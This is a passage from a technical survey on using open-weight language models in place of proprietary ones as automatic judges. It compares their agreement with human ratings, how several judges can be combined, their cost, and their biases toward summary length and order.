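*FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) found a large open model and GPT-4o even closer together. It splits the grading of a summary into small decisions. The judge checks each summary sentence for factual errors, then goes through a list of key facts from the article and marks which sentences contain each one. A program turns these decisions into percentages. Faithfulness is the share of sentences without errors, completeness is the share of key facts that the summary covers, and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

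On faithfulness, Llama3-70B's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.841 with scores based on human annotation, compared with 0.852 for GPT-4o and 0.839 for GPT-4-turbo. Llama3-70B was ahead of GPT-4o on completeness (0.747 to 0.686) and slightly behind it on conciseness (0.444 to 0.467). Older open models did much worse. Llama2-70B has as many parameters as Llama3-70B but reached only 0.147 on faithfulness.

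Song and colleagues calculated these correlations only from replies that the program could read. For completeness and conciseness, this excluded 8% of Llama's replies and less than 1% of GPT-4o's. If Llama tended to fail on long or confusing articles, its correlations leave out some of the hardest items, which makes its lead on completeness a little uncertain. In JUDGE-BENCH, the same failures would have counted against it.

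### Ten judges in 2026

The newer comparison comes from Ahn's *AGORA* (2026), a paper about combining judges. Three proprietary and seven open-weight models rated texts from SummEval, Topical-Chat and WMT22, a set of English–German translations. Each rating covered one text on one dimension. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each model's ratings and the human ratings, averaged over the dimensions.

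| Judge | Type | SummEval | Topical-Chat | WMT22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | open | 0.566 | 0.704 | 0.432 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 0.550 | 0.655 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 0.531 | 0.700 | 0.417 |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | open | 0.495 | 0.567 | 0.358 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 0.480 | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 0.445 | 0.492 | 0.358 |
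| Llama-4-Scout | open | 0.422 | 0.440 | 0.312 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | open | 0.412 | 0.503 | 0.322 |
| Nemotron-120B | open | 0.402 | 0.500 | 0.347 |

Gemma-4-31B, from Google, has the highest score in every column, but it is effectively tied with the best proprietary judge. With 360 responses, a correlation of 0.7 on one quality has a standard error of roughly 0.03, far larger than the gap between 0.704 and 0.700. The results are still strong evidence that an open model can match the three proprietary judges on this task.

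The other six open models each scored below all three proprietary judges on all three datasets. Two of them, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-120B, have about four times as many parameters as Gemma, so size was a poor guide to how well a model judged. A team that replaced GPT-5 with the largest open model it could run might have got a considerably worse judge.

By December 2026, the makers of the proprietary judges and of several open ones had released newer models, so the table does not establish how today's best open and proprietary judges compare.

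Nor does it show that Gemma would give the same ratings as GPT-5. If two judges correlate with people at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If two judges' scores correlate with human ratings at 0.566 and 0.530, the correlation between the two judges can be anywhere from −0.40 to 1.00. In practice, it will be far above −0.40 for judges that have learned from similar text.

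### Why the two studies do not show a trend

GPT-4o scored 0.35 on SummEval in the first study and GPT-5 scored 0.53 in the second. The difference isn't reliable evidence of two years of progress, because no model appears in both studies and almost everything else differed too.

JUDGE-BENCH's prompts generally repeat the human annotators' instructions, whereas Ahn's prompt for SummEval names the dimension, such as "coherence", without defining it and asks for a number from 1 to 5 in a fixed format. Ahn's prompt includes the article only for consistency and relevance, although the human raters had read the article before rating any dimension.

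Such details can change a correlation considerably. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) examined the prompts of G-Eval, a popular method for grading with GPT-4. The fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, whereas SummEval's raters used a scale from 1 to 5 and different criteria. When ChatGPT analysed each summary before rating it, this mismatch significantly lowered its correlation with human ratings. In JUDGE-BENCH, letting GPT-4o reason first raised its SummEval score by 0.10, more than half the apparent progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

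The Topical-Chat scores are even less comparable. Bavaresco and colleagues list 60 items and report kappa for two qualities and Spearman correlation for the other four. Ahn lists 360 responses and averages Spearman correlations over all six qualities.

The human ratings themselves do not seem to be equivalent either. If agreement between annotators were really as low as 0.08, the average of three annotators would have a reliability of about

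3 × 0.08 / (1 + 2 × 0.08) = 0.21

and even a perfect judge could correlate with that average at only √0.21, or about 0.45. Yet every judge but one in Ahn's table scored well above that. The studies probably used different samples or prepared the ratings differently. The jump from 0.26 for GPT-4o to 0.63 for GPT-5 on Topical-Chat is thus no measure of how much judges have improved.

### No test of pairwise comparison

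Both studies test direct scoring of summaries and dialogue, not pairwise comparison. Bavaresco and colleagues left preference judgments for future work, although one of their datasets, LLMBar, pairs each instruction with one output that follows it and one that does not. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 there and Llama had 0.80. These values fell to 0.58 and 0.46 when the wrong output was designed to fool a judge.

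Ahn reports results for pairs, but derives them from the ratings. If a judge gave one summary a 4 and another a 3, it counts as preferring the first. A judge that rates each output separately cannot show position bias, so these results can't be used to predict how Gemma would do in the win-rate tests common in preference training.

### Whether the judges had seen the ratings

SummEval has been public since 2020, so its texts and ratings may be in the training data of any later model. JUDGE-BENCH marks both SummEval and NewsRoom as leaked, based on an earlier audit of what researchers had sent to proprietary models. Using open-weight models does not solve this problem, because their makers often publish the parameters but keep the training data private.

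None of the judges can have memorized the ratings thoroughly, because that would put their correlation with the experts' averages close to 1, and the best on SummEval is 0.566. Weaker effects are harder to rule out. A model may have been trained on papers that describe which of the 16 systems were good, or may recognize the style of a highly rated system. Either would raise its score without making it better at grading new summaries.

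If all the judges benefited equally, the comparison between them would still be fair. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they did, and a small difference would be enough to account for the narrow gaps at the top of Ahn's table. A team can avoid the problem by having people rate a few hundred new outputs and keeping the ratings private.

New outputs would fix another weakness of SummEval, whose summaries come from systems available by 2020. Those systems make different mistakes from current models. Song and colleagues left fluency out of their evaluation because modern models nearly always write fluently. Part of a judge's SummEval score can therefore reflect its ability to detect clumsy sentences, which it will rarely need in practice.

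### Averaging several judges

A team that is not sure which open judge to trust can use several and average their scores. This works for the same reason that averaging repeated measurements does: errors that the judges do not share partly cancel out. Suppose each of J judges correlates at r with the true quality of a text and their errors are independent. The squared correlation between their average and the true quality is then

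J r² / (1 + (J − 1) r²)

If five judges each correlate at r = 0.6 with true quality and their errors are independent, their average score has a reliability of 0.74 and correlates at 0.86 with true quality. Real gains are smaller because language models make many of the same errors.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) argues for using panels of smaller models as judges. Its panel was GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Command R, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. The three models voted on whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On the Natural Questions set, the panel agreed with human verdicts more closely than GPT-4 did, with a kappa of 0.763 compared with 0.627. The panel also averaged scores from 1 to 5 on a harder part of Chatbot Arena, and its ranking of systems was closer than GPT-4's to the ranking from human votes.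 Running all three models cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as running GPT-4 Turbo.

Part of the panel's advantage came from a prompt that suited GPT-4 badly. Telling GPT-4 not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Command R, the panel's only open member, matched that on its own with 0.734, though the task is fairly simple. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere, which makes Command R, and Cohere's annotators supplied the human verdicts on the answers. They did not test summaries or Topical-Chat. The other two panel members were proprietary, so a team that cannot send its data to another company could not use this panel.

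Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *OPENLGAUGE*, built a panel of five open-weight models with 27 to 123 billion parameters. Each model listed the errors in a text and then scored it, and the final score was the plain average. The researchers ran compressed versions of the models on two graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each.

On QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent, the panel's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.689. Its members scored between 0.608 and 0.659 individually, and GPT-4 scored 0.637 with a different prompt. On SummEval, the panel came second to Themis, a model trained to evaluate text. On the dialogue benchmark Topical-Chat, GPT-4 was the best judge, and the panel ranked between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The all-open panel was therefore a good substitute for GPT-4 on summaries but a weaker one on dialogue.

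Changing the rating scale in the prompt had little effect on the panel's average correlation but large effects on some individual models. The panel's stability is useful to a team that has no human ratings for tuning its prompts.

### Weighting judges without human labels

A plain average gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Weighting the judges by their reliability would be better, but measuring reliability normally requires human ratings. Ahn's method, AGORA, estimates it from the judges' ratings alone.

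This is possible because reliable judges tend to agree with one another. In the simplest model, each judge's rating is the true quality plus independent noise. If two judges correlate with true quality at r₁ and r₂, they correlate with each other at r₁ × r₂. With three judges there are three such products, which are enough to find the three unknowns. Suppose judges 1 and 2 correlate at 0.48, judges 1 and 3 at 0.32, and judges 2 and 3 at 0.24. Then

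r₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

and the same calculation gives r₂ = 0.6 and r₃ = 0.4. Nobody had to look at a human rating.

AGORA uses a more detailed model from educational testing, where the same mathematics estimates students' ability from their answers. The probability that a judge rates a text at level k or higher is

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the unknown quality of the text, α is the judge's reliability, and the thresholds βₖ describe how strict the judge is. If βₖ = 0, a judge with α = 2 rates 88% of texts one unit better than average at level k or higher, and 12% of those one unit worse. For a judge with α = 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so its rating carries almost no information. The thresholds account for differences in strictness, since a 4 from a strict judge may mean the same as a 5 from a lenient one.

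The program first estimates the quality of each text by treating all judges as equally reliable. It then finds the α and thresholds that best explain each judge's ratings given those estimates, and uses them to estimate the qualities again. After twelve rounds, it produces a final score in which a judge's weight is roughly proportional to α². Each judge has a separate α for each dimension, since a model may be good at checking facts and poor at assessing coherence. The program also estimates how the dimensions are related, so a rating for coherence can slightly affect the estimate for relevance.

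Ahn tested this on 100 random pools, each with five judges drawn from the ten in the table above. The results below are for the complete datasets. The first row is the average of the ten individual scores.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average single judge | 0.483 | 0.577 |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 0.566 | 0.704 |
| Plain average of five judges | 0.543 | 0.703 |
| Average without the highest and lowest rating | 0.558 | 0.705 |
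| AGORA with five judges | 0.568 | 0.729 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging the judges' ratings, which added 0.06 on SummEval and 0.13 on Topical-Chat over a typical single judge. AGORA added about 0.025 more on each. On SummEval, discarding each text's highest and lowest rating achieved more than half of that extra gain without fitting a model. With only 50 texts, AGORA still beat the plain average by 0.027 on SummEval and 0.013 on Topical-Chat.

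The weighting matters more when a pool contains very bad judges. Ahn took pools of five or seven real judges and added eight fake ones that gave random ratings. On 50 SummEval summaries, the plain average's score fell from 0.523 to 0.410, while AGORA's barely changed, from 0.550 to 0.548.

AGORA's main weakness is that it cannot separate agreement about quality from agreement about something else. In the example with three judges, suppose that judges 2 and 3 both give long summaries higher scores, and that this raises the correlation between them from 0.24 to 0.48. The same calculation now gives 0.57 for judge 1, 0.85 for judge 2 and 0.57 for judge 3. Judge 1 is still the best judge, but its estimate is now lower than judge 2's because it does not share the other two judges' bias.

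Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias common to all the judges, and looked separately at pools containing two models from the same company, such as GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b. AGORA beat the plain average in 96% of those pools. This supports choosing AGORA over the plain average, but the judges' shared errors may have affected both methods.

The results are also limited for someone replacing a proprietary judge, because only 21 of the 252 possible pools of five contain no proprietary model, and Ahn does not report results for those pools separately. Their members would also have been weaker on average.

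Gemma alone did about as well on SummEval as AGORA did with five judges, using a fifth as many calls. But Ahn needed human ratings to identify Gemma as the best judge. Picking the judge in each pool that agreed most with the others, which requires no human ratings, gave 0.560 on SummEval and 0.672 on Topical-Chat. The Topical-Chat result is worse than that from averaging all five judges.

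## Open judges put in place of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in published benchmarks

Some benchmark developers grade outputs with a proprietary judge and then grade the same outputs again with an open one. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) did this for long professional documents such as clinical notes and summaries of court cases. Of the single open judges tested, Qwen2.5-72B gave scores closest to GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.88.

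### Grading with a checklist

The benchmark has 1,050 samples from 11 tasks, each with a reference text written by a person. Every task also has a checklist of 5 to 41 items, which experts either wrote or approved. For a legal case summary, one item is the remedy the plaintiff asked for.

Grading takes two steps. First, a model called the mapper extracts whatever the output contains about each item, or writes "N/A" if there is nothing, and does the same for the reference text. Second, the judge decides, for each item, whether each of the two extracts contains the meaning of the other. Precision is the share of items on which the reference extract contains the meaning of the output extract, and recall is the share on which the output extract contains the meaning of the reference extract. Accuracy is the share on which both are true.

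This task is easier than most judging tasks. The judge doesn't receive the source documents, which run to more than 100,000 tokens in the legal tasks, and it doesn't have to weigh completeness against style. A model that does this task well might still be poor at choosing the better of two summaries.

Ruan and colleagues treated GPT-4o's verdicts as ground truth. For each open judge, they calculated the Pearson correlation between its accuracy scores and GPT-4o's, then averaged it over the tasks. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, not just their order, but it is unaffected by a constant difference between two judges' scores.

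| Open judge | Correlation with GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 |
| Majority of three small models | 0.82 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |

Each verdict on an item is a yes or a no, so three judges can vote on it. If three judges each matched GPT-4o on 80% of items and their mismatches were independent, the majority would match it on

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.90

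of items. The real gain over the best of the three was only 0.02 in correlation, probably because the models share many mistakes and because Llama was much weaker than the other two. There is also some doubt about which models voted. One passage of the paper names the three in the table, but another lists the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large in place of Qwen2.5-7B, and that pool would be neither small nor cheap.

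On four of the tasks, the verdicts of GPT-4o and another proprietary model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a kappa between 0.81 and 0.89. These values are not comparable with Qwen's correlation of 0.88, because kappa counts disagreements on single items, whereas the correlation uses the score for a whole output, in which opposite errors cancel out. Since Qwen was measured against GPT-4o, its agreement with experts could be well below GPT-4o's or above it, within the limits worked out earlier for win rates.

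Agreement with GPT-4o was weakest on the two legal tasks, which were also the hardest for the models under test. The best model scored 16.5 out of 100 on summarizing cases and less than 8 on writing a statement of facts. Ruan and colleagues think complex tasks are harder to judge and recommend a large judge for them, such as Qwen2.5-72B.

They may be right, but low scores can also depress a correlation on their own. Suppose the open judge's score is GPT-4o's score plus a random error. If GPT-4o's scores have a standard deviation of s and the errors have a standard deviation of e, the correlation is

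r = s / √(s² + e²)

The same judging error lowers the correlation more when the scores are bunched together, as they would be if nearly every output failed nearly every item. With errors of 5 points, for example, the correlation is 0.89 when the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and 0.71 when it is 5. The agreement rate on single items would help to tell the two explanations apart.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on tool calls

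*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often open-weight and proprietary judges agree on individual verdicts. The judges assess voice assistants that have to choose the right software tool for a request, such as a hotel search. Each judge reads the conversation, the list of tools and the assistant's response, and answers 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Open-weight Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 80% of verdicts, and the 32B model agreed on more than 85%.

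Some of this agreement is due to chance. When the proprietary judges could see the correct tool call, they accepted roughly three quarters of the responses. An open judge that accepted the same share at random would agree with them 62.5% of the time. If the open judges accept that share, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.47, and 85% to about 0.60.

No substitute could agree perfectly with both proprietary judges, because GPT-5 and Gemini sometimes gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. If they disagreed on 20% of responses, for example, a substitute would have to side with one of them each time and could average at most 90% agreement with the two. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 such disagreements and preferred Gemini's verdict in 52% and GPT-5's in 48%, a difference well within sampling error, so disagreeing with GPT-5 in these cases is hardly evidence of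 a mistake.

The scores also depended on whether the judge was given the benchmark's answers. In one conversation, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica and the assistant correctly described Kingston. The benchmark's answer was a call to a search tool, so both proprietary judges marked the response wrong when given that answer, but right without it. Hiding the answers raised all three assistants' scores but left their order broadly the same.

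### When the ranking survives and the scores do not

Changing the judge can have the same effect. *MMLONGCITE* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models that process images as well as text. The models answered questions about long documents, image collections and videos, and had to cite the pages, images or frames that supported each statement. GPT-5.2 compared each answer with a reference and scored it 0 if wrong, 0.5 if partly right or 1 if right. The researchers then had the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B grade the outputs again.

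The rankings were almost identical, with a Spearman correlation of 0.993 for correctness and 0.999 for citation quality. Citation scores rose by only 0.1 points on average, but correctness scores rose by 4.3 points out of 100. (Models from the Qwen family gained 4.8 points and the others 3.9, so family preference explains little of the rise.)

Scores vary a good deal between tasks, which the average does not show. The table gives correctness scores for five of the systems on two kinds of task: answering questions about a long document and finding one relevant image or passage among many.

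| System | Documents, GPT-5.2 | Documents, Qwen3.6 | Finding, GPT-5.2 | Finding, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.7 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 78.4 |
| GLM-4.6V with reasoning | 70.9 | 77.8 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 72.0 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.8 | 51.8 | 60.6 | 61.1 |

A ranking stays the same if the new judge shifts all systems' scores by similar amounts, or by less than the gaps between them. On the document questions, GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 23 to 83, so most systems kept their places even though their scores rose by different amounts. On the second task, the order changed at the top. Qwen3.6 scored each Gemini model about 6 points lower than GPT-5.2 did, but gave GLM-4.6V the same score. As a result, GLM-4.6V overtook Gemini 3 Flash, and its gap to Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7 points to about one.

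Partial credit can cause such uneven shifts. Suppose a partly right answer earns half credit. Out of 100 questions, system A gets 68 right and 4 partly right, for a score of 70, and system B gets 55 right and 26 partly right, for a score of 68. A more lenient judge counts half of the partly right answers as fully right. A rises to 71 and B to 74.5, so the order changes even though the judge was equally lenient to both. Systems with similar numbers of partly right answers would have kept their order.

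Changing the judge affects pass thresholds more than rankings. If a team accepted only systems that scored at least 75 on the document questions, two would pass under GPT-5.2 and nine under Qwen3.6. Subtracting 4.3 points from every Qwen3.6 score would not reproduce GPT-5.2's scores, because the shifts for individual systems range from about −6 to +11 depending on the task. Anyone who changes a leaderboard's judge should therefore regrade the old entries.

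Qwen's higher scores may be right. Zhou and colleagues had three doctoral students grade 160 answers, half from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and half from ByteDance's stronger Doubao-1.6. On the Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.6 each had a kappa of 0.91 with the students' majority verdict on correctness. On Doubao's answers, GPT-5.2 reached 0.94 and Qwen3.6 only 0.79. Given chance agreement of around 50%, GPT-5.2 differed from the students on two or three of the 80 Doubao answers and Qwen3.6 on about eight. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to trust GPT-5.2 more on answers from stronger models.

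### A rank correlation over six systems

Zhou and colleagues had about thirty systems to rank. A high rank correlation is much weaker evidence when there are only a few. In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) present their system ATRIE, which reads court cases and explains vague legal terms, such as "dwelling" in China's law on theft. To test an explanation, they gave it to a language model along with the facts of a new case. The model decided whether the term applied and gave its reasons. GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 10 how well these reasons matched the court's, and any wrong decision scored 0.

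They compared six methods and repeated the ratings with two open judges. The table shows the average scores, with ranks in brackets.

| Help given to the model | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATRIE's explanation | 5.946 (1) | 5.848 (1) | 6.006 (1) |
| Instruction to think step by step | 5.717 (2) | 5.764 (2) | 5.856 (2) |
| None | 5.658 (3) | 5.481 (4) | 5.589 (5) |
| Explanation by a model without cases | 5.642 (4) | 5.599 (3) | 5.753 (3) |
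| Explanation by legal professionals | 5.630 (5) | 5.456 (5) | 5.642 (4) |
| Official judicial interpretation | 5.573 (6) | 5.425 (6) | 5.562 (6) |

The Spearman correlation between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B is 0.943, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the open model could replace GPT-4o as the evaluator. Only the third and fourth methods changed places, so two of the rank differences are 1 and the rest are 0:

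ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35) = 0.943

For six systems without ties, 0.943 is the highest possible value below 1, and it occurs only when two neighbouring systems swap places. The value would have been the same if the top two had swapped and ATRIE had lost first place. The 32B model's 0.829 comes from one method dropping two places while two others each moved up one. Treating the six methods as a sample of all the methods one might compare gives a rough 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.99 around 0.943.

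The two judges give opposite results on whether a model's own explanation of the term helps. Under GPT-4o, it scores 0.016 points lower than no explanation, while under Qwen2.5-72B it scores 0.118 points higher. GPT-4o's difference is too small to take seriously, so the reversal counts little against Qwen2.5-72B.

ATRIE's first place is weak evidence for the open judges too, because it depends largely on how many cases the model decided correctly. Wrong decisions automatically scored 0 under all three judges, and the model decided 75.0% of cases correctly with ATRIE's explanations, against 71.4% to 72.4% with the other methods. Dividing GPT-4o's scores by these shares gives its average rating for correct decisions, about 7.9 both with ATRIE and with no help. A judge that gave 7.9 to the reasons for every correct decision would also have ranked ATRIE first.

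### Agreement with people and cost per article

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared open and proprietary judges directly with people and recorded what each judge cost. Their benchmark tests research agents, which search the web and write reports, on writing encyclopedia articles. The judge compares each article with a Wikipedia article on the same subject that has passed the site's quality review, and picks the better one on each of 39 criteria for style, neutrality and coverage.

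To choose a judge, they had people decide the winner on every criterion for ten pairs of articles, which gave 390 verdicts.

| Judge | Type | Agreement with people | Cost per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 83.6% | $0.132 |
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 80.7% | $0.128 |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 78.7% | $0.071 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open | 76.4% | $0.024 |
| GPT-5-mini | proprietary | 73.6% | $0.026 |
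| Qwen3-80B | open | 72.3% | run locally |

If the 390 verdicts were independent, an agreement rate near 80% would have a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 390) = 0.020

or 2 percentage points. Qwen3-235B matched people on about 8 fewer criteria than GPT-5 and 19 fewer than Gemini. All the judges ruled on the same criteria, so what matters for comparing two of them is how often exactly one matched people. If this happened on about 80 criteria, the standard error of the difference would be about √80, or 9 criteria. GPT-5's lead over Qwen would then be less than one standard error, and Gemini's about two.

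But the verdicts are not independent, because they come from only ten pairs of articles. A badly organized article may lose on many criteria at once, and a judge that misreads it may get many of them wrong. The judge also decided all the criteria in a category in a single reply. With m verdicts per pair and a correlation of c between the errors within a pair, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)c

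With 39 criteria per pair, a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 2.9 and raises the standard error from 2.0 to 3.4 points. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 4.4 points, almost as large as the gap between Gemini and Qwen3-235B. The order in the table is plausible, but another ten pairs could easily change it. Fifty pairs with eight criteria each would have given a more reliable comparison with about as many verdicts, but people would have had to read more articles.

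The agreement percentages are also inflated because Wikipedia usually wins. In the full benchmark, with Gemini as the judge, the Wikipedia article won about 71% of the criteria on average across 11 agents. If people chose it equally often in the ten pairs, a program that always picked Wikipedia would agree with them 71% of the time, only about a point less than Qwen3-80B. If the judges picked Wikipedia that often too, kappa would be roughly 0.60 for Gemini, 0.53 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Qwen3-235B.

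Replacing Gemini with Qwen3-235B nearly halves the cost of grading, but that cost was already low. Grading 100 articles from each of the 11 agents costs about $145 with Gemini, $78 with Qwen3-235B and $26 with DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-5-mini, which is proprietary, would cost $29, though it agreed with people slightly less often. Qwen3-80B had no fee per request because Wang and colleagues ran it on their own hardware, whose cost the comparison leaves out. They paid annotators $10 an hour, so the $67 saved by switching from Gemini to Qwen3-235B would buy less than seven hours of human checking.

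## An experiment on length and order with nearly equal summaries

Judges with quite different biases can rank systems similarly when the systems differ a lot in quality. But when two outputs are nearly equal, a bias such as favoring the longer one can decide the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured such biases in two open-weight and two proprietary judges.

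### Four judges and 2,400 comparisons

The experiment used 200 articles from the science section of the Guardian, a British newspaper. The articles date from July to October 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Four open-weight models summarized each article: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. The judges were the proprietary GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1.

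Four summarizers form six pairs, so 200 articles give 1,200 pairs of summaries. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 2,400 comparisons per judge. Zarei and colleagues ran the full set twice, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them.

The order of two summaries doesn't change which one is better, so a judge that picks the first summary in both orders must be wrong at least once. This test can reveal errors without human ratings, but a judge that always picked the worse summary would pass it. Because the experiment had no human ratings, it measures self-consistency, not agreement with people. The proprietary judges were also small, cheap models, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning. An open judge that does well against them might still be a poor substitute for a full-sized proprietary model.

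### Length

The summarizers had a word limit of about a tenth of the article's length. When the judges compared the first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs on which they reached a decision.

Some of that preference was probably reasonable. GLM-4.5-Air's typical first draft used only 23% of the target length, and a summary that short has to leave out facts that the others include. The 74% therefore reflects both a bias towards length and a preference for more complete summaries.

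Zarei and colleagues then had a program count the words in each summary and prompt the model to rewrite it until it came within 10% of the target. The longer summary now won only 57% of decided pairs, and winners were on average about one word longer than losers. The four judges' rates of choosing the longer summary ranged from 55% to 59%, so the open and proprietary judges hardly differed in this respect.

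### Order

With the lengths nearly equal, order mattered more. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position both times, as a percentage of its 1,200 pairs. The judges could not call a tie.

| Judge | Article first: picked 1st twice | Article first: picked 2nd twice | Article last: picked 1st twice | Article last: picked 2nd twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open) | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
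| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |

The two figures for each layout add up to the share of pairs on which the verdict flipped. This share ranges from 24% for gpt-oss-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. A judge that tossed a coin would flip on 50% of pairs, but its flips would favour both positions equally, whereas nearly all of DeepSeek's flips favoured the first position.

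In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the position next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes first and the second when it comes last. The prompt template can therefore reverse a judge's position bias. It also affects whether replacing one judge with another looks wise. Replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V3.1 would raise the flip rate from 27% to 53% with the article first, but lower it from 49% to 33% with the article last.

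Not every flip is due to order. When Zarei and colleagues repeated identical prompts to gpt-oss-120b for 50 of the articles, about 15% of its verdicts changed. With the article last, swapping the summaries changed 24% of its verdicts, and these flips favored the two positions almost equally, so more than half of them may be variation between runs. GPT-4o-mini changed only about 2% of its verdicts on identical prompts, but 46% when the order changed. Repeating a prompt is therefore a poor test for position bias. Norman and colleagues found that a judge can have a test–retest reliability above 0.95 and still be severely biased by position.

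Larger judges tend to be less sensitive to order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, the flip rate was 32% for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. But DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had the highest flip rate in the Guardian experiment.

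Zarei and colleagues think that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which summary is better. Their indirect evidence is that the flipped pairs were barely more alike in wording and structure than the other pairs, which they take as a sign that nearly all the pairs were hard to separate. But two nearly identical summaries can still differ in quality if one gets a number wrong.

The verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped were largely coherent. Zarei and colleagues looked at groups of three summaries for which a judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these groups were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts. However, a judge that always picked the longer summary would also be coherent.

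### The "equal" option

An obvious remedy is to let the judge answer "equal". In the next table, a judge counts as inconsistent on a pair if it picks the same position twice or answers "equal" in only one of the two orders. The last column shows how often the judge named the same winner in both orders under the fullest version of the method. All figures are percentages.

| Judge and layout | Overall verdict | Overall verdict with "equal" | By criterion | By criterion with "equal" and analysis | Same winner, fullest version |
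|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 37.7 | 73.8 | 36.0 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9 | 42.8 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6 | 57.2 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, article first | 25.2 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 11.4 | 25.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, article last | 23.7 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
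| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 40.3 | 18.1 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

Allowing "equal" as a single overall verdict raised inconsistency in six of the eight cases. With the article first, GPT-5-mini picked the same position in both orders on 13% of pairs, down from 27%, but on another 26% it answered "equal" in only one order. Answering "equal" once is a milder inconsistency than naming opposite winners, so the totals overstate the harm. With the article first, DeepSeek answered "equal" on only one pair out of 1,200, yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70%, so just mentioning the option changed which summary it picked.

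The option worked much better when combined with a written analysis and separate verdicts on four criteria: factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. The judge first discussed each summary on its own. It then received both analyses along with the article and the summaries, and chose a winner or "equal" on each criterion. It used the same analyses for both orders. This combination reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without the option or the analysis.

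That baseline makes the improvement look larger than it would be for most users, because forcing a choice on every criterion usually made the judges less consistent than asking for one overall verdict. Compared with asking for an overall verdict, the full method reduced inconsistency by 21% to 66% in seven cases and raised it in the eighth (GPT-4o-mini with the article first).

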